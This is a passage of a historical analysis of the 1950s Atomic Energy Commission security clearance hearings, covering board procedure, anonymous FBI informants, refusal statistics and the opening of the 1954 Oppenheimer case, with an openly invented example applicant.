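After the hearing, the board had to decide whether each charge was true or false and how much it mattered, and to give its reasons. It then made a recommendation by majority vote. A member who disagreed had to record a separate recommendation and reasons. The AEC told members to act as "practical men of affairs" and to use the judgment they would use in running their own lives. If they could not find that clearance would be safe, they had to recommend refusal.

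The manager reviewed the entire record and wrote a recommendation to the General Manager. Before writing it, he had to find out how refusing the clearance would affect the atomic programme, and he could not show this information to the person or the person's lawyer. This could matter a great deal for Hale. The contractor might report that it badly needed a metallurgist, or that it had found another one while the case dragged on, and Hale could not see or correct the report.

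If the manager recommended refusal, he had to notify Hale at once and give him a copy of the findings. Hale then had five days to ask for the Review Board and twenty days to submit a written argument. If Hale missed the five-day limit, the manager recommended closing the case. For someone already employed in the programme, the manager also made the arrangements needed to end that employment.

The Review Board worked from the whole record. It did not have to hear Hale again, but it could accept more testimony or argument. It sent its recommendation to the General Manager, who made the final decision.

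| Step | Time allowed in 1950 |
|---|---|
| Person answers the charges and asks to attend a hearing | 10 days from receiving them, unless the manager allows more |
| Person challenges a member of the local board | 72 hours from receiving the names |
| Chairman gives notice of the hearing | At least 48 hours |
| Person asks for the Review Board | 5 days from receiving the manager's unfavourable recommendation |
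| Person submits a written argument to the Review Board | 20 days from receiving the same notice |
| Local board, manager, Review Board and General Manager reach their conclusions | No fixed limit |

Nearly all these limits applied to the person, not to the AEC. Suppose Hale receives the charges on 5 March 1951. He must answer by 15 March and may have to face the board a few days later. The manager can then take four months to study the record without breaking any fixed deadline. The AEC told its officials only to avoid undue delay and to pass cases on as soon as practicable.

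### Who could overrule whom

Neither the local board nor the manager could decide a case that had gone to a hearing. Both made recommendations, and the manager could recommend clearance or refusal regardless of the board's view. If the manager recommended refusal, Hale could ask for his case to go to the Review Board, even if the local board had recommended clearance. If the manager recommended clearance, the case still went to the General Manager, although the same manager could have granted an ordinary clearance without asking Washington.

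If the manager had recommended clearance, the General Manager could still consult the Review Board. The General Manager then had to notify the person, who again had twenty days to submit a written argument. But the person had no right to demand the Board's review in such a case, and the AEC did not make clear whether the General Manager could refuse clearance without it.

The Review Board could disagree with the local board and the manager, and the General Manager could disagree with all of them. The AEC provided no appeal from his decision. The five commissioners could still take up a case, as they had Condon's, but someone like Hale could not require them to.

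### Hearings for job applicants

Before September 1950, Hale would have had no right to any of this. The AEC decided applicants' cases on the investigative report, and applicants could not appeal. If the FBI had confused Hale with another man of the same name, he might never have had a chance to point out the mistake. An employee with an identical report could have had a hearing under the interim procedure.

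The old distinction between employees and applicants can be defended, since employees stood to lose jobs, and sometimes homes in the AEC's towns, while applicants were only hoping for jobs. But a refusal could do lasting harm to a nuclear physicist or a plutonium metallurgist, who had few places to work outside the programme. The AEC also applied the same test to both groups, and a false allegation against an applicant was just as unreliable as one against an employee.

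The change affected many people because the programme was growing so fast. The Santa Fe Operations Office counted about 9,500 contractor employees in mid-1950 and nearly 30,000 three years later, although the later figure includes some construction and ordnance workers whom the earlier one left out. The number of Santa Fe cases heading for hearings rose markedly once applicants had the same rights as employees.

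A hearing was still less useful to an applicant than to an employee. An employee might keep working and earning while the case continued, but Hale would have to wait for a job that the contractor was free to give to someone else. The AEC did not have to compensate him for the delay or keep the post open. Many applicants in his position would have done better to look for other work, even if they had a good answer to the charges.

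### How independent were the boards?

The local boards depended heavily on the regional manager. He was responsible for the screening that raised the doubt, and he issued the charges. He then chose the board members, ruled on complaints that they were biased, and reviewed their recommendation. An honest manager could do all of this fairly, but a person who distrusted him had nobody else to turn to until the case reached Washington.

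The choice of members could make the problem worse. A board might consist entirely of AEC employees, or include employees of a contractor that depended on the AEC for its business. All the members needed Q clearances, a requirement that was hard to avoid if they were to read secret files. The AEC had therefore investigated and approved each of them, and they might worry about how a lenient recommendation would look the next time it reviewed their clearances.

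The Santa Fe office did more than the rules required. In 1950 it set up two permanent panels, one in New Mexico and one in California, with members from science, law, education and business. The members served as consultants and were meant to provide an outside, objective view. Most presumably had other careers, so they had less reason to please the manager than his staff did, though his office still selected them.

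Having to write down their findings gave the boards some influence. A manager who rejected a favourable recommendation knew that the General Manager, and perhaps the Review Board, would read the board's reasons beside his own. A dissenting board member could make sure that these readers also saw the other side of the argument. A board could also make it easier for the AEC to take a risk. In the Brookhaven case of 1947, the outside panel's support helped the commissioners grant a clearance that worried them.

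The AEC had a legal reason for treating all these findings as advice. Congress had made the AEC responsible for the decision, and an outside board could not easily take it over. But the AEC could have kept the final decision and still limited the General Manager's freedom, for example by requiring him to explain in writing why he had rejected a board's findings. The rules of 1950 required reasons from the local board and findings from the manager, but the General Manager only had to notify people of his decision. He could also change the procedure whenever he thought experience or circumstances made this desirable.

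## What could the accused see, answer and challenge at a hearing?

A person whose clearance was in doubt received a written statement of the charges. At the hearing, he or she could bring a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and listen to everyone who appeared. But the person could not read the FBI report that had led to the charges, or question a source whose name the FBI was keeping secret.

By 20 May 1948, five weeks after adopting its interim procedure, the AEC had suspended two scientists at Oak Ridge and called three others before a board, according to a newspaper report, *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Atom Plant*. The newspaper expected about 30 more cases.

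### How a board ran a hearing

The AEC held its hearings in private. The three board members sat with the accused, their lawyer, authorised AEC staff and anyone else the board chose to admit. The chairman ruled on disputed points, but the other two members could outvote him. In its 1950 rules, the AEC told board members to avoid "the attitude of a prosecutor" and to make clear to everyone that the hearing was "an inquiry and not a trial".

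A nervous machinist probably found such a board easier to face than a prosecutor, but he lacked the protections that a defendant has. For example, a jury in a criminal trial may not treat a defendant's silence as a sign of guilt, whereas an AEC board could hold it against a person if he refused to testify.

This left some people at risk whether they answered or stayed silent. Robert Hale, the invented metallurgist, left a political club off his security questionnaire. If he says nothing, the board may assume the worst. If he admits he left it out on purpose, he confirms a Category A charge and may also be confessing to a crime, since it was illegal to lie to a federal agency.

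Witnesses could swear an oath, affirm or do neither, and the board decided how much weight to give that choice. The board told witnesses about the federal laws against perjury and false statements.

### How specific the charges were

The charges had to be as specific as security allowed, and detailed charges were much easier to answer. If the charge against Hale is that he "associated with communists" in 1941, he can deny it but hardly disprove it. If the charge is that he visited a named party member in Cleveland every Sunday that spring, he can explain the visits, or produce a landlord who remembers that he was living in Chicago.

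If the manager added charges during the case, the person could ask for an adjournment, and the board had to grant it if the short time for answering the new charges would cause undue hardship.

### What the board read

Before making its recommendation, the board had to consider the FBI's reports as well as the testimony. The AEC barred the board from showing those reports to the accused or their lawyer. The ban covered everything in them, including praise from former employers and statements whose sources would have been willing to be named.

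| Material | Local board | Accused person |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of charges | Yes | Yes |
| FBI reports | Yes | No |
| Names of confidential informants | Often not | No |
| Testimony at the hearing | Yes | Yes, apart from any Restricted Data that the person could not see |
| Transcript | Yes | A free copy on request, without any Restricted Data |
| The board's findings and reasons | Yes, since it wrote them | The AEC promised only the manager's findings, and only if he recommended refusal |

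The reports had weaknesses that a reader could not easily detect. *The Operation of Personnel Security Programs* (1955), by Yale law professor Ralph Brown, describes how investigators produced them. Brown was writing mainly about the civil service, but the AEC relied on the same bureau. Agents interviewed friends, neighbours, colleagues and teachers, and sometimes the person's grocer or hairdresser. They also checked the files on anyone whose name came up along the way.

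According to Brown, agents took sketchy notes or none during interviews, and many interviewees later claimed that the agents had misrepresented them. Editing the raw material into a finished report could introduce more mistakes. The reports were supposed to include favourable information, but agents were looking mainly for signs of disloyalty or risk, and Brown thought some stress on the unfavourable was almost unavoidable.

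A board reading such a report was therefore at least two steps away from what a neighbour had told the agent. The person under investigation might have immediately spotted a mistake, such as a wrong date or a confusion between two brothers, but was not allowed to read the report.

### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing and repeated in it by another person or a document. Courts exclude much of it because nobody can question the original speaker. AEC boards admitted it and gave it "such weight as the circumstances warrant". They could accept any spoken or written evidence that a reasonable person would think helped to settle the issues.

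Relaxed rules of evidence also helped the accused. The AEC told its boards to allow them the "utmost latitude" in deciding what was relevant. Hale, for instance, could submit a letter from a former employer in Ohio without paying for him to travel to Washington State. A person without a lawyer had less reason to fear losing on a technicality.

But these rules helped the AEC more than they helped the accused. The AEC's case usually began with an FBI report, which was largely hearsay. Hale had to collect his own letters in the few weeks before the hearing, whereas the FBI could interview people in every town where he had lived.

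Boards also had to judge witnesses partly by their demeanour and by how likely their stories were. They could watch Hale hesitate over a date or contradict himself, but had no way to observe an absent informant like this.

### Who had to prove what

In practice, the accused carried the burden of proof, because a board that was unsure whether clearance would be safe had to recommend refusal. The AEC did not formally place the burden on either side.

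Suppose a board member thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Hale hid his club membership on purpose. A criminal court would acquit Hale on that evidence, and he would win a civil case in which the other side had to show that deliberate concealment was more likely than not. The board member could still vote to refuse him clearance, because he might think the risk too great to trust Hale with atomic secrets. The AEC did not say how much doubt was enough to refuse clearance.

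The doubt had to be about danger, though, not just about whether a charge was true. A member could be certain that Hale's wife visited her communist brother every month and still recommend clearance if the member thought the visits gave the brother no influence over Hale.

Some boards went further. According to Time's *The Atom*, the majority in J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 case wrote that "any doubts whatsoever must be resolved in favor of the national security". Taken literally, this would have disqualified almost everyone, since no investigation can remove every doubt about a person.

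*The Federal Employee Loyalty-Security Program*, a 1956 article in the Washington University Law Quarterly, defended a low threshold for refusing clearance. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because society prefers that to convicting the innocent. A security programme is meant to keep risky people out, the article argued, so it cannot be designed mainly to protect the accused. This is a reasonable argument for refusing clearance on less evidence than a conviction requires. But it does not justify using unreliable evidence, because an official who will accept a 5 per cent risk but not a 30 per cent one needs to know which one he faces.

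### Lawyers

The AEC let people choose their own lawyers but did not promise to pay for them. The best figures on cost come from 50 cases, drawn from several federal security programmes, which the lawyer Adam Yarmolinsky published in 1955. *The Federal Employee Loyalty-Security Program* reports that the lawyers spent between four and 400 hours on a case. Their fees ranged from $50 to $1,750 and averaged $367, though four lawyers charged nothing. The government did not reimburse these fees, even when the employee won.

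A lawyer who spent 400 hours on a case and charged no more than $1,750 earned less than $4.40 an hour. Anyone with a complicated case therefore needed either savings or a lawyer willing to charge little. Scientists could also get some free help from the Scientists' Committee on Security, a volunteer group to which Phelps and Pollard both belonged. According to their *Physics Physicists and Security* (1956), the group gave informal suggestions to scientists with clearance problems to help them get the full protection of the rules, but it did not judge individual cases.

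A lawyer at a hearing faced two limits. The first was that the chairman had to keep Restricted Data from anyone not authorized to hear it, so a lawyer without a clearance could not hear testimony about it. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that even Oppenheimer's lawyer never received a clearance. This limit probably mattered little in many cases, since a dispute about a brother-in-law or a past club membership need not involve atomic secrets.

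The second limit was the ban on showing anyone's FBI report to that person's lawyer. Even a lawyer with a Q clearance, whom the AEC trusted with bomb designs, could not read what a neighbour had told the FBI about his client.

The AEC did not have to send a lawyer to present the case against the person. The board could ask most of the questions itself, and AEC representatives could also give evidence. Whoever called a witness questioned that witness first. If the manager assigned someone to help the board, that assistant could use the FBI reports, while the person's lawyer had to guess what they contained.

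### Witnesses, transcripts and reasons

The 1946 Act gave the AEC the power to subpoena witnesses, or order them to appear, but the AEC's 1950 procedure did not give the local boards or the accused any way to use that power. A board that needed a witness could ask the manager to arrange for the witness to attend and answer questions from the accused and the board. The manager had to make every effort to do so, but the AEC warned that "confrontation may not be possible", because a source was confidential or "for other reasons".

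A company disputing a contract with the AEC had a clearer right to question the witnesses against it than a person contesting the loss of a clearance. Under the AEC's rules for contract appeals, dated 23 August 1950, every witness was subject to cross-examination and normally had to testify under oath. The AEC's security rules, dated only twenty days later, gave no right to confront witnesses, even sources who had nothing to do with intelligence work. The AEC therefore could not fully justify the difference by arguing that contract disputes seldom depended on secret sources.

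When a board asked the manager for more investigation, it could also suggest people to interview. This was the nearest substitute for cross-examination. It could work well if the board knew what to ask, but the accused, who knew best where a story was weak, could not read it.

New evidence could still be admitted after the hearing. The request to submit it went to the board if the board had not yet sent its recommendation, and otherwise to the manager. Whoever received the request had to check that the evidence was relevant and that the person was not at fault for failing to produce it earlier.

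### How secret information became a charge

A confidential informant's statement passed through several hands before it reached a hearing:

1. An FBI agent interviewed the source and agreed to conceal the source's identity. The source might be an undercover agent inside the Communist Party or a neighbour who did not want any trouble. The FBI also concealed information from wiretaps in the same way.
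2. The FBI assessed how reliable the source was and put the statement in its report without a name.
3. The AEC read the report and decided whether the statement was substantially derogatory. It often had to do so without knowing who had made the statement.
4. The manager turned the statement into a charge and left out any detail that might identify the source.
5. The person answered the charge, and the board compared the answer with the report.
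6. The board could ask for the source to appear. If the FBI refused, the board could still rely on the statement.

The fourth step caused much of the harm to the defence. A date, a place or the words of a conversation would have helped the accused answer a charge, but could also have revealed who had been there. If only two people were in the room, any accurate account of the conversation identified the informant.

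According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Ten*, the AEC's first chairman, David Lilienthal, objected that the FBI would not name the sources of the allegations in its reports. The same notes describe an April 1947 FBI report in Oppenheimer's file, which relayed a claim that someone connected with atomic bomb work had boasted of having "already told Russia all". The informant turned out to be a 12-year-old boy. An official who saw only the word "informant" might have taken the claim seriously.

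### Robert Hale's hearing

In the continuing invented case, Hale receives three charges in March 1951. The first is that he deliberately left the political club off his questionnaire, and the second that his wife regularly visits her communist brother. The third is new to him: "It has been reported that you were an officer of the club in 1941." This charge is the most dangerous because holding office could make his membership a Category A matter.

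At the hearing on 2 April, Hale testifies that he went to four meetings and never held office. His wife describes her visits to her brother, and his lawyer submits letters from two former employers. The lawyer asks who reported that Hale was an officer. The chairman replies that the source is confidential. The manager asks the FBI, at the board's request, to produce the source, and the FBI refuses.

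Hale remembers that the club's treasurer in 1941 was Daniel Price. Price could clear up the matter, but he would have to admit that he was an officer of a club on the Attorney General's list. If he now works for an AEC contractor, he could lose his own clearance. Hale's lawyer also worries that the board may see Price's help as proof that the two men are still close. Price does not testify. The people who knew most about a suspect organisation were often its former members, who also risked the most by testifying.

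Two board members accept the informant's statement, because the FBI considers the source reliable and Hale has an obvious reason to deny it. They conclude that they cannot find it safe to clear him. The third member would clear him, because the statement gives no date and describes nothing that Hale did as an officer. The manager sides with the majority. Hale asks for the Review Board, but the transcript contains only his denial, with no testimony against him. His lawyer has to write an argument against a statement he has never read. The General Manager refuses the clearance.

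In this example the informant had confused Hale with Price. One question about the treasurer's appearance would have exposed the mistake. But if the informant had been an undercover agent who watched Hale collect the dues, the board would have had the same three charges, the same denial and the same anonymous statement, so it had no good way to tell the two situations apart.

### The arguments over informants

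The government had good reasons to protect some of its sources. An undercover agent in the Communist Party could provide useful information for years if the party did not discover him. Testifying at a single hearing would expose him, so the FBI would lose any later information and he might be in danger. Neighbours and colleagues might also refuse to talk if they knew the accused could question them.

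The prevailing legal doctrine also held that a government job was a privilege, so the government could take it away without the procedures of a criminal trial. *The Federal Employee Loyalty-Security Program* cites the leading case, *Bailey v. Richardson*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the loyalty programme in 1950. The Supreme Court divided equally in 1951, which left the ruling in place. The doctrine applied less clearly to employees of AEC contractors. Nobody had a right to see atomic secrets, but these people worked for private employers, and the government was affecting jobs it had not given them.

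Justice William O. Douglas thought the doctrine ignored what a loyalty case did to a person. He called such a case "the most crucial event in the life of a public servant" and wrote that a person who lost was branded for life. Losing a clearance could do similar harm to a nuclear physicist.

Brown pointed out that the FBI protected all its informants, including casual ones who did not want their role known. This weakens the government's case considerably, because the argument about undercover agents does not apply to a former landlady, for example. She has no secret work to protect, and her reasons for wanting anonymity may include embarrassment or an old quarrel over the rent. The FBI's own assessment of a source could not replace cross-examination either. It could show that the source had usually been right before, but not that the source had correctly identified one man at a meeting ten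 years earlier.

The fear that ordinary people would stop talking deserves more weight, and some surely would have. But those willing to repeat their statements in person would have been more useful to a board than a larger number who would speak only anonymously. The AEC could also have treated an anonymous statement as a lead and refused to base a decision on it unless an agent found other evidence. The FBI could then have kept its secret sources, although the AEC would have had to clear some people whom it suspected but could not investigate further.

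*The Federal Employee Loyalty-Security Program* supported cross-examination, confrontation, proper notice and the power to compel witnesses, except where national security required secrecy. It also discussed a proposal for a special board that would question informants whom the government could not identify to the employee. Such a board would quickly have discovered that one informant was 12 years old, but it would have been less likely to discover that another had quarrelled with Hale in 1941. It would not have known to ask about the quarrel unless someone had given Hale the informant's name or at least asked him who might hold a grudge against him.

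Wulf cites Brown's later book, *Loyalty and Security* (1958), for the view that the AEC had in some respects set an example for other agencies. But its handling of informants still depended on what the FBI would allow. Phelps and Pollard wrote that the AEC's new rules of May 1956 took "more realistic cognizance" of the problem of confronting witnesses. In 1959 the Supreme Court dealt with the same problem for defence contractors in *Greene v. McElroy*.

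### What Yarmolinsky's cases show

One of Yarmolinsky's cases shows how a hearing could go, though it came from the army, not the AEC. Time's *Security* describes a civilian typist in the Signal Corps who had no access to classified documents. The army charged him with being "closely associated" with his father, whom someone had reported to be a communist. The typist replied that he disapproved of communism and had never got along with his father, partly because of politics. At his hearing in 1954, the lawyer advising the board asked what he read and learned that he read little beyond the sports pages.

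The typist at least knew what he had to answer, since the charge named his father. But he had to defend his family life and what he read to keep a job that involved no secrets. A typist at an AEC contractor would not have needed a Q clearance if he never saw Restricted Data, though one who typed secret reports could have faced the same charge under the AEC's criteria.

Most of the charges in Yarmolinsky's 50 cases concerned communism, and most concerned events long past. Of the 51 people charged, 29 faced allegations of communist affiliations, 21 of associations with communists or sympathisers outside the family, and 17 of having a relative who sympathised with communism. Old allegations were especially hard to answer without a name or a date, because witnesses had moved away and people had forgotten what happened.

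Twenty-nine of the 51 people got their jobs back. Suspended employees waited an average of eight and a half months for a final decision, usually without pay, although those who were cleared received back pay. The final authorities often disagreed with the boards that had heard the evidence. Of 22 people whom a board had found against, they cleared ten, rejected eight and took no action on the other four. Yarmolinsky had no access to the government's files, so his collection may favour the employees. Even so, the ten reversals make it hard to be confident in the boards' findings.

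## How many people were investigated, heard and refused?

The FBI investigated about 200,000 people for the AEC between January 1947 and the end of 1950. The AEC had enough doubt about 2,300 of them to review their cases further, and it cleared about 700 of those. The other 1,600 either left before the AEC reached a decision or failed to get clearance. The AEC had held only about 400 hearings by March 1953.

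### The available counts

The totals for 1947 to 1950 come from the Atomic Energy Commission's January 1951 report to Congress. They cover everyone the AEC took over from the army and the people it later considered for jobs or other close work with the programme. The AEC did not divide the 1,600 into refusals and departures, or show how many had an existing clearance revoked.

The Santa Fe Operations Office kept a more detailed count for the three years to June 1953. It requested about 21,000 investigations in the first two years and 10,960 in the third.

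| Period | Who counted | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | AEC, for Congress | More than 40,000 full FBI investigations |
| January 1947 to December 1950 | Atomic Energy Commission | About 200,000 people investigated; 2,300 cases reviewed further; 700 people cleared after review; 1,600 refused or gone before a decision |
| January 1949 to June 1951 | Holmes & Narver | About 2,900 new Q clearances; 4,100 P approvals; 1,500 cases with neither a clearance nor a formal refusal |
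| July 1950 to June 1953 | Santa Fe office | About 31,960 investigations requested; 700 files held; 56 cases sent to hearings, with 28 people cleared, 18 refused, 2 cases cancelled and 8 undecided |
| Up to March 1953 | AEC officials | About 400 hearings; about 0.6 per cent of Q clearance requests turned down |
| 1947 to 1953 | Federal loyalty programme | 26,236 cases sent to boards; 560 people removed or refused on loyalty grounds |

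These figures give the following rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed further, whole AEC | 2,300 ÷ 200,000 | 11.5 |
| People refused or gone before a decision, whole AEC | 1,600 ÷ 200,000 | 8.0 |
| Files held, Santa Fe | 700 ÷ 31,960 | 21.9 |
| Cases sent to hearings, Santa Fe | 56 ÷ 31,960 | 1.8 |
| Refusals after a hearing, Santa Fe | 18 ÷ 31,960 | 0.6 |

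At Santa Fe, about one request in 1,800 ended in a refusal after a hearing. If the AEC had also refused all eight people whose cases were undecided, the rate would have risen only to about one in 1,250.

If the AEC as a whole held 400 hearings and the FBI investigated at least 200,000 people, there were at most two hearings per thousand investigations. The true rate was lower because investigations continued after 1950, so Santa Fe's rate of 1.8 per thousand was probably not unusually low.

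Santa Fe held files almost twice as often as the AEC gave cases further review in its first four years. The two counts may not measure the same thing, because some of the 700 files were presumably false alarms from local security branches.

People who reached a hearing had a better than even chance of clearance. The AEC cleared 28 of the 46 people whose cases it decided at Santa Fe, or 61 per cent. The share was similar in Yarmolinsky's collection, where 29 out of 51 people got their jobs back. These proportions are high given that the boards heard the harder cases. Officials handled about 85 per cent of cases with derogatory information through an informal interview instead of a hearing.

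### Refusals without a hearing

In a March 1953 discussion with the General Advisory Committee, the AEC's panel of scientific advisers, AEC officials said that the AEC turned down about 0.6 per cent of Q clearance requests. That rate is hard to reconcile with the number of hearings. If it applied to the 200,000 people investigated by the end of 1950, the AEC turned down 1,200 of them, three times as many as had a hearing by 1953. At least two thirds of those turned down would then have had no hearing.

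Some of these refusals could date from before September 1950, when applicants had no right to a hearing. That would not explain the Santa Fe figures, though, because nearly all of them are later. A rate of 0.6 per cent there would mean about 190 refusals, but only 18 people lost their cases after a hearing.

The officials gave the committee a possible explanation when they said that the AEC never denied a clearance without a hearing unless the employer withdrew its request. A contractor whose candidate was in difficulty could therefore withdraw the request and hire someone else, and the AEC may have counted the request as turned down. The candidate would have lost the job without receiving any charges.

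Someone may also have misplaced a decimal point. A rate of 0.06 per cent would mean 120 refusals among 200,000 people, which is 30 per cent of 400 hearings. That fits well with the record at Santa Fe, where the AEC refused clearance in 32 per cent of the cases sent to hearings. But it would also mean that few applicants were refused without a hearing before 1950, and that nearly all of the 1,600 people left voluntarily. The number of refusals by the end of 1950 could be anywhere from about a hundred to more than a thousand.

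### People the counts leave out

Many applicants dropped out before anyone made a decision. Holmes & Narver processed 8,500 cases between January 1949 and June 1951, and 1,500 of them (18 per cent) were unfinished. Some applicants withdrew, some failed the medical requirements, and others were no longer available. The firm did not separate people who feared what the FBI would find from people who found other work while they waited. If one in 50 of the 1,500 withdrew out of fear, that would be 30 people, more than the AEC refused after hearings at Santa Fe in three years.

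The firm's count also excludes people it rejected after its own checks, about 11 per cent of applicants by 1953. They had no charges to answer and nobody to appeal to, and some may never have known why they were rejected.

Resignations are harder to interpret. An employee who resigned during an investigation might have had something to hide, been unwilling to spend months defending a brother's politics, or wanted a different job. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Supplement to FAS Newsletter* (1949), the AEC's separation rate in 1948 was 36.9 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for the federal government and 54.8 per cent for manufacturing. At that rate, about 850 of 2,300 employees would leave within a year for ordinary reasons. The real number among the 2,300 people whose cases the AEC reviewed was probably smaller, since some were applicants and many reviews took less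 than a year. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat all 1,600 as people the AEC had found to be risks.

Doubts about a person could also keep them from doing work that involved no secrets. In 1953 I. I. Rabi, the physicist who chaired the General Advisory Committee, asked AEC officials about using people for unclassified research if they could not get clearance. W. J. Williams, whose office saw every doubtful case, replied that the AEC could approve this outside the national laboratories, but he thought nobody with substantially derogatory information on file should have a job inside them. He worried about leaks and about visitors assuming that anyone working there was cleared. People turned away on these grounds had not needed a Q clearance for the work, so the figures for Q clearances would not include them.

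A person the AEC cleared might face the same allegations again. The AEC put its evaluation of a case in its own file but did not generally send it to the FBI, so if a scientist moved to the Defense Department, the department could receive the FBI's derogatory information without learning that the AEC had considered it and granted clearance. When the FBI found that it had confused two people, it added a correction to the record but left the mistaken information in the file.

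### How long cases took and what they cost

In March 1953 an FBI investigation took about 45 days and cost $205, but Holmes & Narver's workers waited an average of 102 days for clearance before the 1954 tests. When planning the next Pacific tests in December 1955, the firm and the AEC allowed 120 days for a Q clearance and 60 for an L clearance. Paperwork and screening took up part of the time beyond the FBI investigation. If a file contained derogatory information, officials also checked whether the person had already had a hearing, which often delayed the decision.

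By a rough estimate from the Santa Fe figures, a case took about five months once it went to a hearing. The office sent 56 cases to hearings in three years, or about 19 a year, and eight were unfinished at the end. The estimate (8 ÷ 19 of a year) assumes that cases arrived at a steady rate and that the number unfinished was typical. Hearings became more common after applicants gained the right to them, so the true average was probably somewhat shorter.

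A Civil Service Commission investigation cost $196, only $9 less than one by the FBI. At those prices, the investigations Santa Fe requested in the year to June 1953 cost about $2.2 million, and sending 7,268 of them to the Civil Service Commission saved about $65,000. The 1952 transfer of most investigations therefore reduced the FBI's workload much more than the AEC's spending.

Reducing the number of people who needed clearance saved far more. In the year to June 1952, officials reduced the areas of Los Alamos that people needed a Q clearance to enter unescorted, and took steps to stop unnecessary requests. They processed 3,750 fewer Q clearances than in the previous year, though neither the workforce nor hiring fell. At the FBI's 1953 price, those 3,750 investigations would have cost about $770,000.

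At about $200 each, the AEC's 31,960 Santa Fe investigations cost $6.4 million, or roughly $355,000 for each of the 18 people refused after a hearing. An earlier search for disloyal federal employees had cost much less per dismissal. According to Wulf, Congress gave the FBI $100,000 in June 1941 to investigate federal employees suspected of subversive membership or views. The government reviewed several thousand complaints and dismissed 36 people, which cost the FBI's fund about $2,800 per dismissal. A committee of officials still called the results "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended".

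The comparison is unfair to the AEC in one respect. The 1941 investigators started with people whom somebody had already accused, while the AEC had to investigate everyone who needed access. Investigating everyone may also discourage spies from applying, but it may discourage good physicists with communist relatives too, and a count of refusals would include neither group.

### The 1949 dispute over emergency clearances

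In 1949 the AEC came under attack, partly over its emergency clearances, which it granted before the FBI had finished investigating. That spring the public learned that an avowed communist held an AEC fellowship for non-secret research, and that a bottle containing 289 grams of uranium had gone missing at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. Staff recovered nearly all the uranium from laboratory waste, and the FBI found no evidence of espionage.

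On 22 May Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, a Republican from Iowa, accused the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement" and demanded his resignation. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Hickenlooper had chaired, held hearings on his charges from 26 May to 25 August. He cited the number of emergency clearances as evidence that Lilienthal was careless about security.

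Lilienthal answered that emergency clearances were "calculated risks" that the AEC had to take to keep the programme moving at full speed. The Federation of American Scientists reported that two members of the committee also defended him. Representative Jackson pointed out that Hickenlooper had known about the practice during his two years on the committee, one of them as chairman. Representative Price added that the military liaison committee, which represented the armed forces in dealings with the AEC, had agreed to the clearances. These were good answers to the charge that Lilienthal had acted alone or in secret, but they did not address whether the practice was safe.

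Hickenlooper wanted to support his argument with about twenty individual files, but the committee refused to examine them in public. He tried replacing the names with letters and leaving out identifying details. According to Hewlett and Duncan, this failed because he could not describe a case usefully without making the person recognisable. The committee took up the files in closed session.

Later reports showed that the AEC revoked only a very small percentage of its emergency clearances. This is only limited reassurance, because few people failed to get clearance by the ordinary route either. If the AEC had given emergency clearances to 1,000 people who were no riskier than everyone else it investigated, about 11 or 12 of them would have had reports that required further review. They could have been reading secret documents for six weeks or more before anyone in the AEC saw those reports,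 even if it eventually cleared them all. The AEC also decided which clearances to revoke, so the low number could reflect good decisions about whom to clear or lenient decisions about whose clearance to revoke.

The Joint Committee divided largely by party. Time reported that the ten Democrats praised the AEC and that six Republicans voted against the majority's report. After studying the disputed cases, the majority found no reason to condemn the AEC's security procedures. In a three-page minority report, Hickenlooper called the AEC's security loosely administered.

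### Comparison with the federal loyalty programme

President Truman's loyalty programme produced larger totals. Between 1947 and 1953, 26,236 cases went to loyalty boards, and the government removed or refused 560 people on loyalty grounds, or 2.1 per cent (560 ÷ 26,236). At Santa Fe, the AEC refused clearance to 32 per cent of the people whose cases went to hearings (18 ÷ 56). These percentages do not show that the AEC was fifteen times as harsh.

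The main difference is in which cases reached a board. A loyalty board could clear someone from the file alone, without a hearing. The AEC settled most of its doubtful cases before a board saw them, so its boards received fewer and harder cases. Santa Fe's 700 held files are a closer match for the loyalty boards' cases, and the 18 refusals were 2.6 per cent of those files. By this measure the two programmes look almost equally strict.

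That similarity may be a coincidence, because the AEC could also refuse clearance to people whose loyalty it did not doubt. Some federal departments had separate powers to dismiss people as security risks, and a total that counts only loyalty cases omits those dismissals.

The AEC's national figure of 1,600 includes people who resigned before a decision, but the 560 and Santa Fe's 18 do not. Comparing the 1,600 with the 560 would therefore make the AEC look much harsher than it was.

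## How were the rules applied to J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1954?

In 1954 the AEC refused to restore the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos during the war. A local board heard 40 witnesses between 12 April and 6 May and voted two to one to recommend refusal. The commissioners voted four to one to refuse on 29 June. Oppenheimer had more lawyers, witnesses and time than most people the AEC charged. But the lawyer presenting the case against him had studied the secret files alongside the board, and the FBI was reporting Oppenheimer's dealings with his lawyers to the AEC's chairman.

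### The clearance of 1947

Oppenheimer taught physics at Berkeley before the war and gave money to the Communist Party until 1942. His brother, sister-in-law, wife and former fiancée had all been party members. The army knew about these ties when he took charge of Los Alamos in 1943 and kept him under surveillance. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee, which in October 1949 advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. By 1953 Oppenheimer was only a consultant, with a contract due to end on 30 June 1954.

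The commissioners had cleared Oppenheimer unanimously in 1947, without a hearing. According to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, vouched in writing for his loyalty and character. In its *Decision and Opinions*, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) stressed that no board had ever weighed the accusations against Oppenheimer on the basis of sworn testimony. This was also true of nearly everyone else the AEC had cleared.

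### Borden's letter and the charges

On 7 November 1953 William Borden, a former staff director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The New York Review of Books notes that Borden's letter contained nothing new, but that clearance standards were far tighter than in 1947. An online chronology, Losin's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, quotes the FBI's assessment that Borden had distorted many of his points to make them more forceful. The FBI still considered Oppenheimer a serious threat.

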